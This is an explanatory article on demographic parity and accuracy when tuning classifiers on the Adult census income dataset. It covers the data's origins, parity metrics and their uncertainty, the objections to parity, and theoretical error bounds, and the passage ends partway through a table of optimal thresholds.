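# Accuracy and demographic parity when tuning classifiers on the Adult census income data

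## The Adult census data and the task of tuning a small neural network

The Adult data set describes 48,842 people who answered a US government survey in 1994. Researchers use it to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, schooling and occupation. It also includes each person's sex and race, which is partly why it has become the usual test data set in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions put some groups at a disadvantage. Researchers in that field call sex or race a sensitive attribute when they use it to group people and check a model for unequal treatment.

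About 76 per cent of the people in the table earn 50,000 dollars or less. A model that predicts low income for everyone, the majority-class classifier, is therefore right about 76 per cent of the time, and it makes the same prediction for men and women. An ordinary trained model is more accurate, but it predicts high income much more often for men than for women. In Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data*, a tutorial for an open-source fairness toolkit, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) classifies 85.2 per cent of 19,537 held-out people correctly. It predicts high income for 25.4 per cent of the men and 7.7 per cent of the women. These shares are the two groups' selection rates. The difference between them, here 17.7 percentage points, is the parity gap, which is zero when a model satisfies demographic parity.

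Nine points of accuracy came with a gap of almost eighteen points. The tutorial's code drops the sex column before training, but this did not prevent the gap because other columns act as proxies for sex (one has the values "Husband" and "Wife"). Researchers who tune models on Adult want to know how many of those nine points they must give up to narrow the gap, and whether they can narrow it just by choosing a model's settings well.

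### Where the table came from

The Adult data come from the 1994 annual social and economic supplement to the Current Population Survey, as Ding, Hardt and colleagues showed in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The Census Bureau runs this survey of about 60,000 households a month, which supplies the official US unemployment figures. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at Silicon Graphics, donated the data in 1996 to the public UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's entry, *Adult* (1996), gives the source as the "1994 Census database", which could be mistaken for the national census, held only in years ending in zero.

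They matched records in Adult to records in the survey supplement, which has more than 400 candidate variables, none of them named in the notes to Adult. For each Adult column, they searched for likely variables. With two exceptions, they kept a variable only if every row of Adult had a row in the survey with the same values for that variable and all the variables already matched. Thirteen of the fifteen columns (fourteen features and the label) matched exactly, and country of birth matched very closely. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, probably because they could not reproduce one of Becker's filters.

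Becker kept people over 16 who worked some hours, had an income above 100 dollars and had a value above 1 in a column named fnlwgt. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets used in fairness research, describes that column's precise meaning as unclear. Six of the fourteen features are numbers: age, fnlwgt, education as a numerical grade, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. The other eight are categories: type of employer, education level, marital status, occupation, role in the household, race, sex and native country. Around 7 per cent of rows lack a value for employer, occupation or country, and researchers who drop those rows are left with 45,222 people.

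Trained interviewers collected the answers in a household survey, by telephone or in person, and participation was voluntary, according to a datasheet by Ding, Hardt and colleagues. But respondents tend to under-report income, and the Census Bureau capped recorded capital gains at 99,999 dollars to protect people's identities. The label's cut-off of 50,000 dollars is also a difficulty, because that was a high income in 1994 and many fairness results depend on the cut-off.

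Predicting income from the Adult data has little practical use. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived, and people who work with it usually pretend that it is something else. The Fairlearn tutorial treats the label as a record of whether a person repaid a loan, so "selecting" someone means lending to them. This makes the parity gap matter morally, because a refused loan may harm someone, while a wrong guess about their income does not.

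### Men and women in the table

The share of a group whose true label is positive is its base rate. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) gives the counts from which the base rates follow:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32,650 | 16,192 | 48,842 |
| Income above 50,000 dollars | 9,918 | 1,769 | 11,687 |
| Base rate | 30.4% | 10.9% | 23.9% |

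These figures agree with the original file. The code in Fairlearn's *Get Started* prints the same totals of men and women. The file's original notes, preserved in University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, give the share of high earners as 23.93 per cent. *FAHT* (2019), a paper on decision trees, reports a difference of 19.45 points between the sexes, which matches the counts exactly.

Based on the table, predicting low income for everyone is right for 89.1 per cent of women and 69.6 per cent of men. The Fairlearn model is accurate for 92.6 per cent of women and 81.5 per cent of men, a gain over that constant prediction of about 3.5 points for women and 12 for men. Its higher accuracy on women therefore does not mean that it has learned more about predicting women's income.

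Even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity, with a gap of 19.5 points, because it would reproduce the base rates. The logistic regression has a slightly smaller gap because it predicts high income too rarely for both sexes. But its relative disparity is larger, since women's selection rate is about 30 per cent of men's, while their base rate in the labels is 36 per cent of men's.

High-earning women are also scarce, which makes some measurements imprecise. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) set aside 30 per cent of the data for testing, which included 501 high-earning women and 2,862 high-earning men. Its estimate of how often the model recognises a high earner had 5.7 times as much variance for women as for men. This noise affects any check for equal opportunity, the condition that true high earners have the same chance of a positive prediction in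 each group.

### From accuracy benchmark to fairness benchmark

For its first decade or so, Adult was used mainly to test accuracy. The 1996 notes list the error rates of sixteen learning methods, from 14.05 per cent for a version of naive Bayes to 21.42 per cent for a nearest-neighbour rule. Fairlearn's logistic regression, with an error rate of 14.8 per cent, would have been among the better ones. There seems to be little room to improve accuracy with these fourteen features, at least for standard methods.

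The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding and colleagues could find is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), in which Calders and colleagues looked for an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given two-valued attribute. This condition is demographic parity. They chose Adult partly because it records sensitive attributes. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) then made the data popular. Its method replaces each person's features with probabilities of belonging to various "prototypes", and it fits the prototypes so that men and women are equally likely to be assigned to each one. A classifier that uses only these probabilities then has little information about sex.

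After that, researchers kept using Adult because new methods had to be compared with old ones, which already had results on it. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it by 2021. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, which surveyed a narrower collection, found Adult in 118 articles and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, in 81. The survey suggests that such datasets became popular because early and influential papers used them. It finds modest merits in them: they come from real human processes, include sensitive attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups. It advises scepticism towards sweeping claims about the real world based on them.

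Researchers have kept using Adult despite this advice. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 of the studies it covered. *FairRF* (2026) uses it in searching for models that are both accurate and fair, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) takes two of its six test tasks from it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still introduces it as one of two "canonical" benchmarks.

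### What there is to tune in a small network

A multilayer perceptron is a basic kind of neural network. It takes a row of numbers as input, so each categorical feature must first be converted into a set of columns, with a one in the column for the row's category and zeros in the others. This turns Adult's fourteen features into about a hundred columns. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative (a common rule, though others exist). The next layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs. A final unit turns the result into a probability of high income, and the usual rule is to predict "high" when that probability exceeds one half.

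The networks in the tuning experiments on Adult are tiny by current standards, with one to four layers of 2 to 32 units each. With 105 input columns, a network with one layer of two units has 215 parameters, and one with four layers of 32 units has about 6,600.

Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the true labels for a small batch of people, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. It repeats this many thousands of times. The standard procedure does not use the parity gap, so whatever gap the finished network has is a by-product of training.

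A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training begins. Examples are the number of layers, the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. A configuration is one complete set of these choices, such as two layers of 16 and 8 units, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64 people. If each layer can have its own width, there are 954,304 possible arrangements of the layers alone. Nobody trains them all, so tuning means finding good configurations after trying perhaps a few hundred.

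Neural networks are not an obvious choice for the Adult data. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) compared a network of four fully connected layers with logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small trees. They tried various batch sizes, training lengths and optimisers for the network and kept the best version, while two of the other models used default settings. The network was still the least accurate, and gradient boosting was the most accurate. Small networks are useful for tuning research because they train quickly and have many settings to vary.

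To compare configurations fairly, a researcher divides the people in the data into three sets. The researcher fits the weights on the training set, chooses between configurations on the validation set, and uses the test set only once the choice is final. The validation error is the share of wrong predictions on the validation set. The test set is needed because the best of hundreds of configurations will have done well partly by luck with the particular people in the validation set, so its validation error will make it look more accurate than it is. A small parity gap can also be partly due to luck.

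The original Adult files contain 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing, and researchers who keep this split usually take a validation set from the training file. On the full test file, the standard error for a model like the Fairlearn one is about 0.3 percentage points for the error rate and a little over 0.5 for the demographic parity gap. The gap is noisier because it is the difference between two rates, each measured on only some of the people.

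### Choosing when there are two scores

With validation error as the only score, tuning has a simple end: take the configuration with the lowest. Once the parity gap counts too, two models may each be better than the other in one respect. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Validation error | Parity gap (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.8% | 17.0 | keep |
| B | 15.5% | 12.0 | keep |
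| C | 16.1% | 13.5 | strike out: B is better on both |
| D | 17.6% | 5.0 | keep |
| E | 18.3% | 5.0 | strike out: D has the same gap and less error |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and the gap and strictly better on one. Other models dominate C and E, so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick either. The remaining models, A, B and D, form the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. The majority-class classifier, with an error of 23.9 per cent and no gap, would also be on the front, at the end with the smallest gap, because none of the five models has a gap of zero.

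The front does not determine which model to use. Zemel and colleagues faced this choice when they tuned their method, whose hyperparameters include weights for accuracy and parity. They tried a grid of values and used two rules to pick winners on the validation set. The first rule was to take the smallest gap. If we add the majority-class classifier to the invented models, this rule selects it, though it is no help to a lender. The second rule was to take the largest value of accuracy minus gap. This selects D, which scores 77.4 (82.4 minus 5.0), narrowly ahead of the majority-class classifier at 76.1. That choice seems more sensible, but the rule gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of gap, and someone who gave accuracy four times as much weight would choose B.

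The Fairlearn tutorial trains 31 logistic regressions that put different pressure on the demographic parity gap, discards the dominated ones and plots the rest for the user to choose from. The gap varies much more than the accuracy does, so a modeller can remove a good part of it while losing little accuracy. No model can reach the tutorial's ideal of perfect accuracy and no gap on Adult, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the gap in the labels.

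## How demographic parity is defined and computed

To write demographic parity as a formula, let Ŷ be the prediction, with 1 for high income and 0 for low, and let A be the sensitive attribute, here 0 for women and 1 for men. The condition is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The left side is the women's selection rate and the right side is the men's. If the two rates are equal, the model's prediction for a person provides no information about their sex. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a model can satisfy it with predictions that are mostly wrong.

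Trained models almost never satisfy demographic parity exactly, so researchers measure the distance from it. If p₀ is the women's selection rate and p₁ is the men's, the parity gap is |p₀ − p₁|, which papers on tuning often call DSP, the difference in statistical parity. Some toolkits report the signed difference p₀ − p₁ instead. *Bias metrics*, in the documentation for the open-source toolkit TrustyAI, defines it as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so a negative value means that the unprivileged group is worse off. The choice affects averages over repeated runs, since signed gaps of −0.02 and +0.02 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.02.

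A third form is the ratio p₀/p₁, which is 1 under parity and falls towards 0 as the disparity grows. Besse and colleagues call this ratio disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation sets a limit on it.

Users who can accept a small gap set a tolerance ε and require |p₀ − p₁| ≤ ε. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) call such a model ε-fair and give a gap below 0.1 as an example. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2.

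### A worked example

Suppose a validation set contains 9,790 men and 4,860 women, and a model predicts high income for 2,448 of the men and 389 of the women.

- Men's selection rate: 2,448 / 9,790 = 0.250
- Women's selection rate: 389 / 4,860 = 0.080
- Parity gap: 0.250 − 0.080 = 0.170 (signed form: −0.170)
- Ratio: 0.080 / 0.250 = 0.32

Women are 33 per cent of this validation set but only 14 per cent of the people the model selects.

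Another sample of people would give slightly different rates. For each person the model's prediction is 0 or 1, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The average over n people has variance p(1 − p)/n. The men and women are separate samples, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, and the standard error is its square root:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 9,790 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 4,860) = 0.0059.

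A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.012, either way, from roughly 0.159 to 0.181. It reflects only the chance variation in which people are in the validation set. It is calculated for a fixed model, so it leaves out the variation from retraining the same configuration with different starting weights.

Taking the absolute value also causes a problem when the gap is near zero, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. A model whose true selection rates were both 19 per cent would still show an average gap of about 0.6 percentage points on this validation set. A model with a measured gap of half a percentage point may therefore be as close to parity as these data can show.

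*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the ratio's confidence interval and applies it to 29,825 people from Adult. In the true labels, the ratio of women's to men's rates was 0.36, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.39. The ratio was 0.25 (0.21 to 0.30) for a logistic regression and 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37) for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The paper concludes that both models reinforce the disparity in the data. The evidence is clear for the logistic regression, whose interval lies wholly below that of the labels, but weaker for the random forest, whose interval overlaps with that of the labels.

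### More than two groups

Race in Adult has five categories, which give ten pairs of groups. The usual solution is to report only the pair whose selection rates differ most. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the gap as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest. With two groups, these are the same as the formulas above. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend this rule to models that predict more than two classes by taking the largest difference over all classes and all pairs of groups. They justify it with John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off.

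Fairlearn's guide illustrates the calculation with 18 people in three groups. The model selects 3 of 4 people in the first group, 3 of 6 in the second and 4 of 8 in the third. The rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.67. If the model had rejected one more person in the first group, all three rates would be 0.5 and the gap would be zero. The smallest groups often have the highest and lowest rates because their rates vary most by chance, so intervals are especially important for the small racial groups in Adult.

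### Moving the decision threshold

The network predicts high income when its score exceeds a threshold t, usually 0.5, so the parity gap depends on t as well as on the network.

To see how, take invented scores that match the worked example at t = 0.5. Convert each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and suppose that these follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, centred on −1.35 for men and −2.81 for women. The selection rates at different thresholds are then:

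| Threshold | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 81.4% | 13.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 50.7% | 23.8% | 26.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 8.6% | 1.8% | 6.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 0.13 |

The demographic parity gap is zero when the model selects everyone or no one, and largest in between. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the gap from 17 points to 1.4, even though the model's scores don't change. A tuning method can also shrink the gap at a fixed threshold by choosing hyperparameters that make the network score everyone lower. In the limiting case, the network predicts the majority class for everyone and so selects no one.

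A stricter condition does not depend on the threshold. Fairlearn's guide defines it for models that predict a number as requiring the share of people whose prediction exceeds z to be the same in every group, for every z. For a classifier's scores, this means that men's and women's scores have the same distribution. Parity at t = 0.5 is much weaker and can disappear if a lender changes the threshold.

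### When the gap and the ratio disagree

In the table, the gap shrinks as the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.95, while the ratio gets steadily worse. The two are linked by a simple identity. If men have the higher rate, then

gap = p₁ × (1 − ratio).

In the worked example, the gap is 0.25 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.17. The gap cannot exceed the men's selection rate, so a model that selects few people has a small gap however unequally it selects them.

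The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model selects 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, and another selects 5 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women. The first has a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 0.6, while the second has a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 0.2. The second model is better by the gap but much worse by the ratio. In the validation set above, the first model would select 729 women and the second about 49.

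The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on which label is called positive. The model in the worked example rejects 75 per cent of men and 92 per cent of women. The ratio of these rejection rates is 0.82, which suggests a much smaller disparity than the selection-rate ratio of 0.32, though both describe the same predictions. The gap is 17 points either way. Since each measure can mislead, it is safest to report both selection rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

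### Measures that use the true label

Other fairness measures also depend on whether the predictions are correct. We calculate them from a confusion table for each group, which counts people by true label and prediction. The tables below are invented, but they fit the selection rates in the worked example and the base rates in Adult.

| Men | Predicted high | Predicted low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
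| Truly high | 1,800 | 1,174 | 2,974 |
| Truly low | 648 | 6,168 | 6,816 |
| Total | 2,448 | 7,342 | 9,790 |

| Women | Predicted high | Predicted low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high | 280 | 251 | 531 |
| Truly low | 109 | 4,220 | 4,329 |
| Total | 389 | 4,471 | 4,860 |

The true positive rate is the share of true high earners whom the model recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of low earners whom it wrongly predicts to be high earners. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two conditions based on these rates. With Y for the true label, equal opportunity requires

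P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1),

so that, in the lending story, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Equalised odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, which is the same equation with Y = 0. Perrone and colleagues measure the two differences separately, as DEO for true positives and DFP for false positives, while Fairlearn reports the larger of the two.

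Two more measures are common. Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A), and equal accuracy requires the same overall share of correct predictions. The model in the example scores as follows:

| Measure | Quantity compared | Men | Women | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 |
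| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 60.5% | 52.7% | 7.8 |
| Second half of equalised odds | False positive rate | 9.5% | 2.5% | 7.0 |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that are right | 73.5% | 72.0% | 1.5 |
| Equal accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 81.4% | 92.6% | 11.2 |

The model comes very close to satisfying predictive parity but is far from satisfying demographic parity. The equal-opportunity figure is much less certain than the demographic parity gap because it is based on only 531 high-earning women. Its 95 per cent interval is ±4.6 percentage points, four times as wide as the interval for the demographic parity gap.

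These conditions conflict because the base rates differ. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times its false positive rate. If a model satisfies equalised odds, men and women share the same two rates, and subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap = (men's base rate − women's base rate) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

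Suppose the model predicted high income for 60.5 per cent of high earners and 9.5 per cent of low earners among women, as it does among men. The demographic parity gap would then be the difference in base rates times the difference between these two rates, 0.195 × 0.510, or about 10 points. It would be zero only if the base rates were equal or if the model predicted high income equally often for high and low earners, which would make its predictions useless. A perfect predictor has rates of 100 and 0 per cent, so its gap equals the difference in base rates, 19.5 points.

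Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as education. Fairlearn's guide explains the reason for it using 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer applicants. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. It is difficult to decide which differences are relevant, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy for the sensitive attribute can hide the disparity. On Adult, comparing people with the same role in the household would put wives and husbands in separate groups, leaving almost nothing to compare.

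### The case for demographic parity

The main argument for demographic parity is that it does not rely on the recorded label. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey that matches fairness measures to applications, recommends it when labels come from flawed or biased measurement. If managers gave women worse appraisals than they deserved, a model that satisfied equal opportunity on those appraisals would reproduce the bias. Demographic parity can also be used when the true label is missing, as it is for rejected loan applicants, who never had a chance to repay.

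According to Fairlearn's guide, anyone using demographic parity has to assume either that the data misrepresent the world or that they represent it correctly but the world is unjust. If neither is true, demographic parity may not measure anything meaningful. The first assumption seems weak for Adult. People under-report their incomes in surveys, but there is no obvious reason to think that misreporting explains most of a 19.5-point difference in base rates. The case for using demographic parity on Adult therefore rests mainly on the second assumption, that the difference in pay is unjust or should not decide who gets a loan, which statistics cannot settle.

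A second argument for demographic parity is that it neutralises proxies, meaning features that encode group membership. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) acknowledge this in *Fairness Through Awareness*, though they mainly argue that fairness means treating similar people similarly. Demographic parity constrains outcomes, so it applies whichever columns the model uses.

The same paper shows how, without parity, a company can drive away most of a minority even if it treats similar people alike. Suppose the minority is a tenth of the population, and nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people in the majority. The company shows everyone with a low score the same advertisement. If it wants to get rid of the minority, it can make that advertisement hostile, which drives away 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority.

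### Objections and replies

Dwork and colleagues object that demographic parity constrains how many people a model selects from each group, but not which ones. A company could deliberately choose unqualified members of a minority and then use their poor results to justify future discrimination. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also describe a milder version, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take little care to invite the best. Hardt and colleagues add that no malice is necessary, because a model with little training data on one group will select poorly from it.

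The confusion tables show how much this matters. To match the men's rate of 25 per cent, the model would have to select 1,215 women, 826 more than it does now. If it drew them at random from the women it had rejected, it would pick up about 46 high earners and 780 low earners. Only 27 per cent of the selected women would then be high earners, compared with 74 per cent of the selected men. If it instead ranked the women perfectly, it would include all 531 high earners, and the share would rise to 44 per cent. Care in selection thus makes a large difference, but it cannot close the rest of the distance, because there are not enough high-earning women in the data. (A lender could also select fewer men, and the rule with the lowest error under parity generally adjusts both groups.)

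One reply is that parity can be pursued together with accuracy. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that optimising accuracy under the parity condition removes some of parity's major defects. Wilms and Heitz (2026) explain why in *Fairness vs Performance*. Among all decision rules that satisfy demographic parity, the best one for the decision-maker sets a separate threshold for each group and selects everyone above it, so it chooses the people most likely to succeed in each group rather than selecting carelessly.

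This reply answers most of the objection for searches on Adult, since they minimise validation error as well as the gap, but not all of it. Women are only a third of the people in the data, so mistakes about them affect the overall error less than equally frequent mistakes about men. The optimality result also assumes good estimates of each person's chance of success, and a small network may estimate this poorly for high-earning women, who are rare.

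Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity between the groups while also requiring that similar people within each group receive similar treatment. Their method matches each member of the minority to a range of counterparts in the majority, making the matches as close as possible and giving similar people similar counterparts. It then treats each member of the minority as it treats those counterparts. This prevents a company from deliberately picking the wrong members of the minority, but it needs a measure of how similar two people are for the task, and they acknowledge that supplying one is one of the hardest parts of their approach. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also starts from parity and adds similar treatment as a constraint, because adjusting predictions to achieve parity can otherwise harm individuals.

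Parity for women as a whole also doesn't guarantee parity for subgroups of women. On Adult, a model could reach it by selecting many wives and hardly any single women. Dwork and colleagues call the malicious use of this loophole subset targeting. An auditor can check combinations of attributes as separate groups, but each group has fewer people, so its selection rate is noisier.

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, while equal opportunity always permits it. They think such a predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it only matches the actual outcomes. This is persuasive if the label is a good measure of what people deserve. If it is not, the perfect predictor reproduces the label's flaws, and so does a model that satisfies equal opportunity. The disagreement is therefore about the label, and it is harder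 to resolve when Adult is treated as a lending problem, as it usually is, because the label records income and not repayment.

Wilms and Heitz object that comparing selection rates assumes a positive decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. A loan helps a person who can repay it but may harm one who cannot. If a lender reaches parity by lending to many women who then default, women have a worse outcome despite the equal rates.

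No measure in this section can establish by itself that a model discriminates. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score uses a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group but gives no other information about whether they will repay. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment but differs between groups. Only the first looks like profiling, yet labels, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only those three quantities, including the parity gap and the equal-opportunity difference, must therefore give the same result for both.

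## Theory: the lowest error possible at a given gap

A perfect predictor on Adult has a parity gap of 19.5 points, the difference between the base rates (30.4 per cent for men and 10.9 per cent for women), so any model with a smaller gap must make some mistakes. The minimum number of mistakes is easy to calculate for a predictor with access to the true labels, but harder for a real model, which has only probabilities.

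### A lower bound from the base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof has two steps, the first of which bounds the error rate within a single group. Suppose a model selects 20 per cent of the men, although 30.4 per cent of them have high incomes. Starting from perfect predictions, each error changes the number of men selected by one, so the model must be wrong about at least 10.4 per cent of men. In general, a group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its selection rate and its base rate.

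The second step uses parity, which gives both groups the same selection rate, s. Then

men's error + women's error ≥ |0.304 − s| + |s − 0.109| ≥ 0.195.

The last inequality holds because the distances from s to two fixed points add up to at least the distance between those points.

If a model keeps a demographic parity gap of size d, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.195 − d. With no gap, at least one group must therefore have an error rate of 9.7 per cent or more. The proof assumes nothing about the model or its features, so the bound applies equally to a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of rules written by hand. In the 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon compare the theorem to an uncertainty principle.

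The bound also applies to networks trained to remove information about sex from their inner layers. If the values in a hidden layer have similar distributions for men and women, any prediction computed from them must have a small gap. As long as the base rates differ, removing more of this information therefore raises the lower bound on the errors.

### What an all-knowing predictor would lose on Adult

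The bound weights the two groups equally, but the overall error rate weights them by size, and men make up 66.8 per cent of the people in Adult and women 33.2 per cent. Overall error at parity is therefore lowest when all the mistakes are about women. The predictor classifies every man correctly and selects 30.4 per cent of women, or about 4,919, to match the rate for men. Only 1,769 women have high incomes, so about 3,150 of these predictions are wrong, which gives an error rate of 6.5 per cent over the whole dataset.

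Lowering the men's selection rate to 10.9 per cent would also achieve parity, but would mean rejecting about 6,350 high-earning men, an overall error of 13 per cent. Both options reach the lower bound exactly, because the two groups' error rates add up to 19.5 points whichever group has the errors.

If a gap of 0.1 is acceptable, the predictor has to raise the women's selection rate only to 20.4 per cent, which produces about 1,530 mistakes, or 3.1 points of error. Each point of gap removed adds a third of a point of error, because women make up a third of the table. If women made up half the table and the base rates stayed the same, exact parity would add 9.7 points of error instead of 6.5.

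These figures do not predict how much accuracy an ordinary model would lose by reaching parity. The logistic regression in the Fairlearn tutorial misclassifies 18.5 per cent of men and 7.4 per cent of women, a total of 25.9 points. That total already exceeds the bound of 19.5, so the bound does not rule out such a model reaching parity without additional mistakes. To show that parity still reduces accuracy, and to estimate by how much, we need to consider the model's predicted probability for each person.

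### Why uncertain cases are cheap to change

Suppose that a woman has a 45 per cent chance of having a high income, given the model's inputs. The model predicts low income, which has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong, while predicting high income would have a 55 per cent chance. Changing the prediction adds only a tenth of a mistake on average, but it raises the women's selection rate by as much as selecting any other woman would.

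For a person whose probability of high income is p, changing the better prediction to the worse one adds |2p − 1| mistakes on average. This increase is zero at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0 or 1. For the all-knowing predictor, p is always 0 or 1, so every such change adds one mistake. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, state this as a theorem. The accuracy that a threshold rule gains when the permitted gap widens is the sum of these increases over everyone whose prediction changes, divided by the number of people.

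Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult shows how large the difference can be. They trained one network, with hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units, to predict income, and a second, the adversary, to predict each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer. They also trained the first network to make the adversary fail, with a weight that set how much this second aim counted. After they dropped rows with missing values, the base rates were 31.0 and 11.3 per cent, a difference of 19.7 points. The last column gives their bound at each measured gap.

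| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap | Least possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

With a weight of 5, the gap fell by almost 16 points, to 3.2, while the error rose by 0.9 points. A predictor that knew every true label would need an error of about 5.4 per cent to reach the same gap. Its total error would still be much lower than the network's because it starts from zero.

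The results are consistent with the bound but are only a weak test of it, because the measured sums are far above the minimum in every row. The last row probably reflects a training failure. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error but reduced the gap by only 0.4, and the theory below doesn't explain why error would rise so much for such a small reduction.

### The optimal rule

If we know each person's probability of high income, we can work out which model has the lowest error at any gap. Let π₁ be the men's share of the population and π₀ the women's. A model that selects no one has an error equal to the overall base rate. Selecting a person whose probability is p changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is negative when p is above 0.5, which is why that is the ordinary threshold.

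To include the gap, the Lagrangian method adds it to the error with a weight λ and minimises the total:

error + λ × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate).

Selecting one man adds 1 − 2p to the count of mistakes and raises the men's selection rate by one over the number of men. If we multiply everything by the size of the population, his contribution to the total is (1 − 2p) + λ/π₁. A woman's contribution is (1 − 2p) − λ/π₀, since selecting her narrows the gap. The total is lowest if the model selects exactly those people whose contribution is negative:

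- select a man if p > 1/2 + λ/(2π₁)
- select a woman if p > 1/2 − λ/(2π₀)

With λ = 0.1, the threshold on Adult is 0.5 + 0.1/(2 × 0.668) = 0.575 for men and 0.5 − 0.1/(2 × 0.332) = 0.349 for women. The women's threshold moves about twice as far because there are about half as many women as men, so selecting one more woman changes the gap about twice as much as rejecting one more man.

The weight λ is also the rate at which error rises as the gap shrinks. Selecting a woman at the threshold of 0.349 adds 0.30 mistakes on average. Multiplying by the women's share gives 0.1 points of error for each point of gap removed. The same calculation for rejecting a man at 0.575 also gives 0.1. The two rates must be equal at the optimum, because otherwise changing more predictions in one group and fewer in the other would lower the error at the same gap. For the all-knowing predictor, the rate is 0.33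 for women and 0.67 for men, so it changes predictions only for women.

The invented scores from the previous section show what the whole front might look like. If we treat the scores as true probabilities, they imply base rates of 30.4 per cent for men, as in Adult, and 14.5 per cent for women, somewhat higher than in Adult. The optimal rules are then:

| λ | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (points) | Added error (points) |
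|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.537 | 0.425 | 22.7% | 10.5% | 12.2 | 0.1 |
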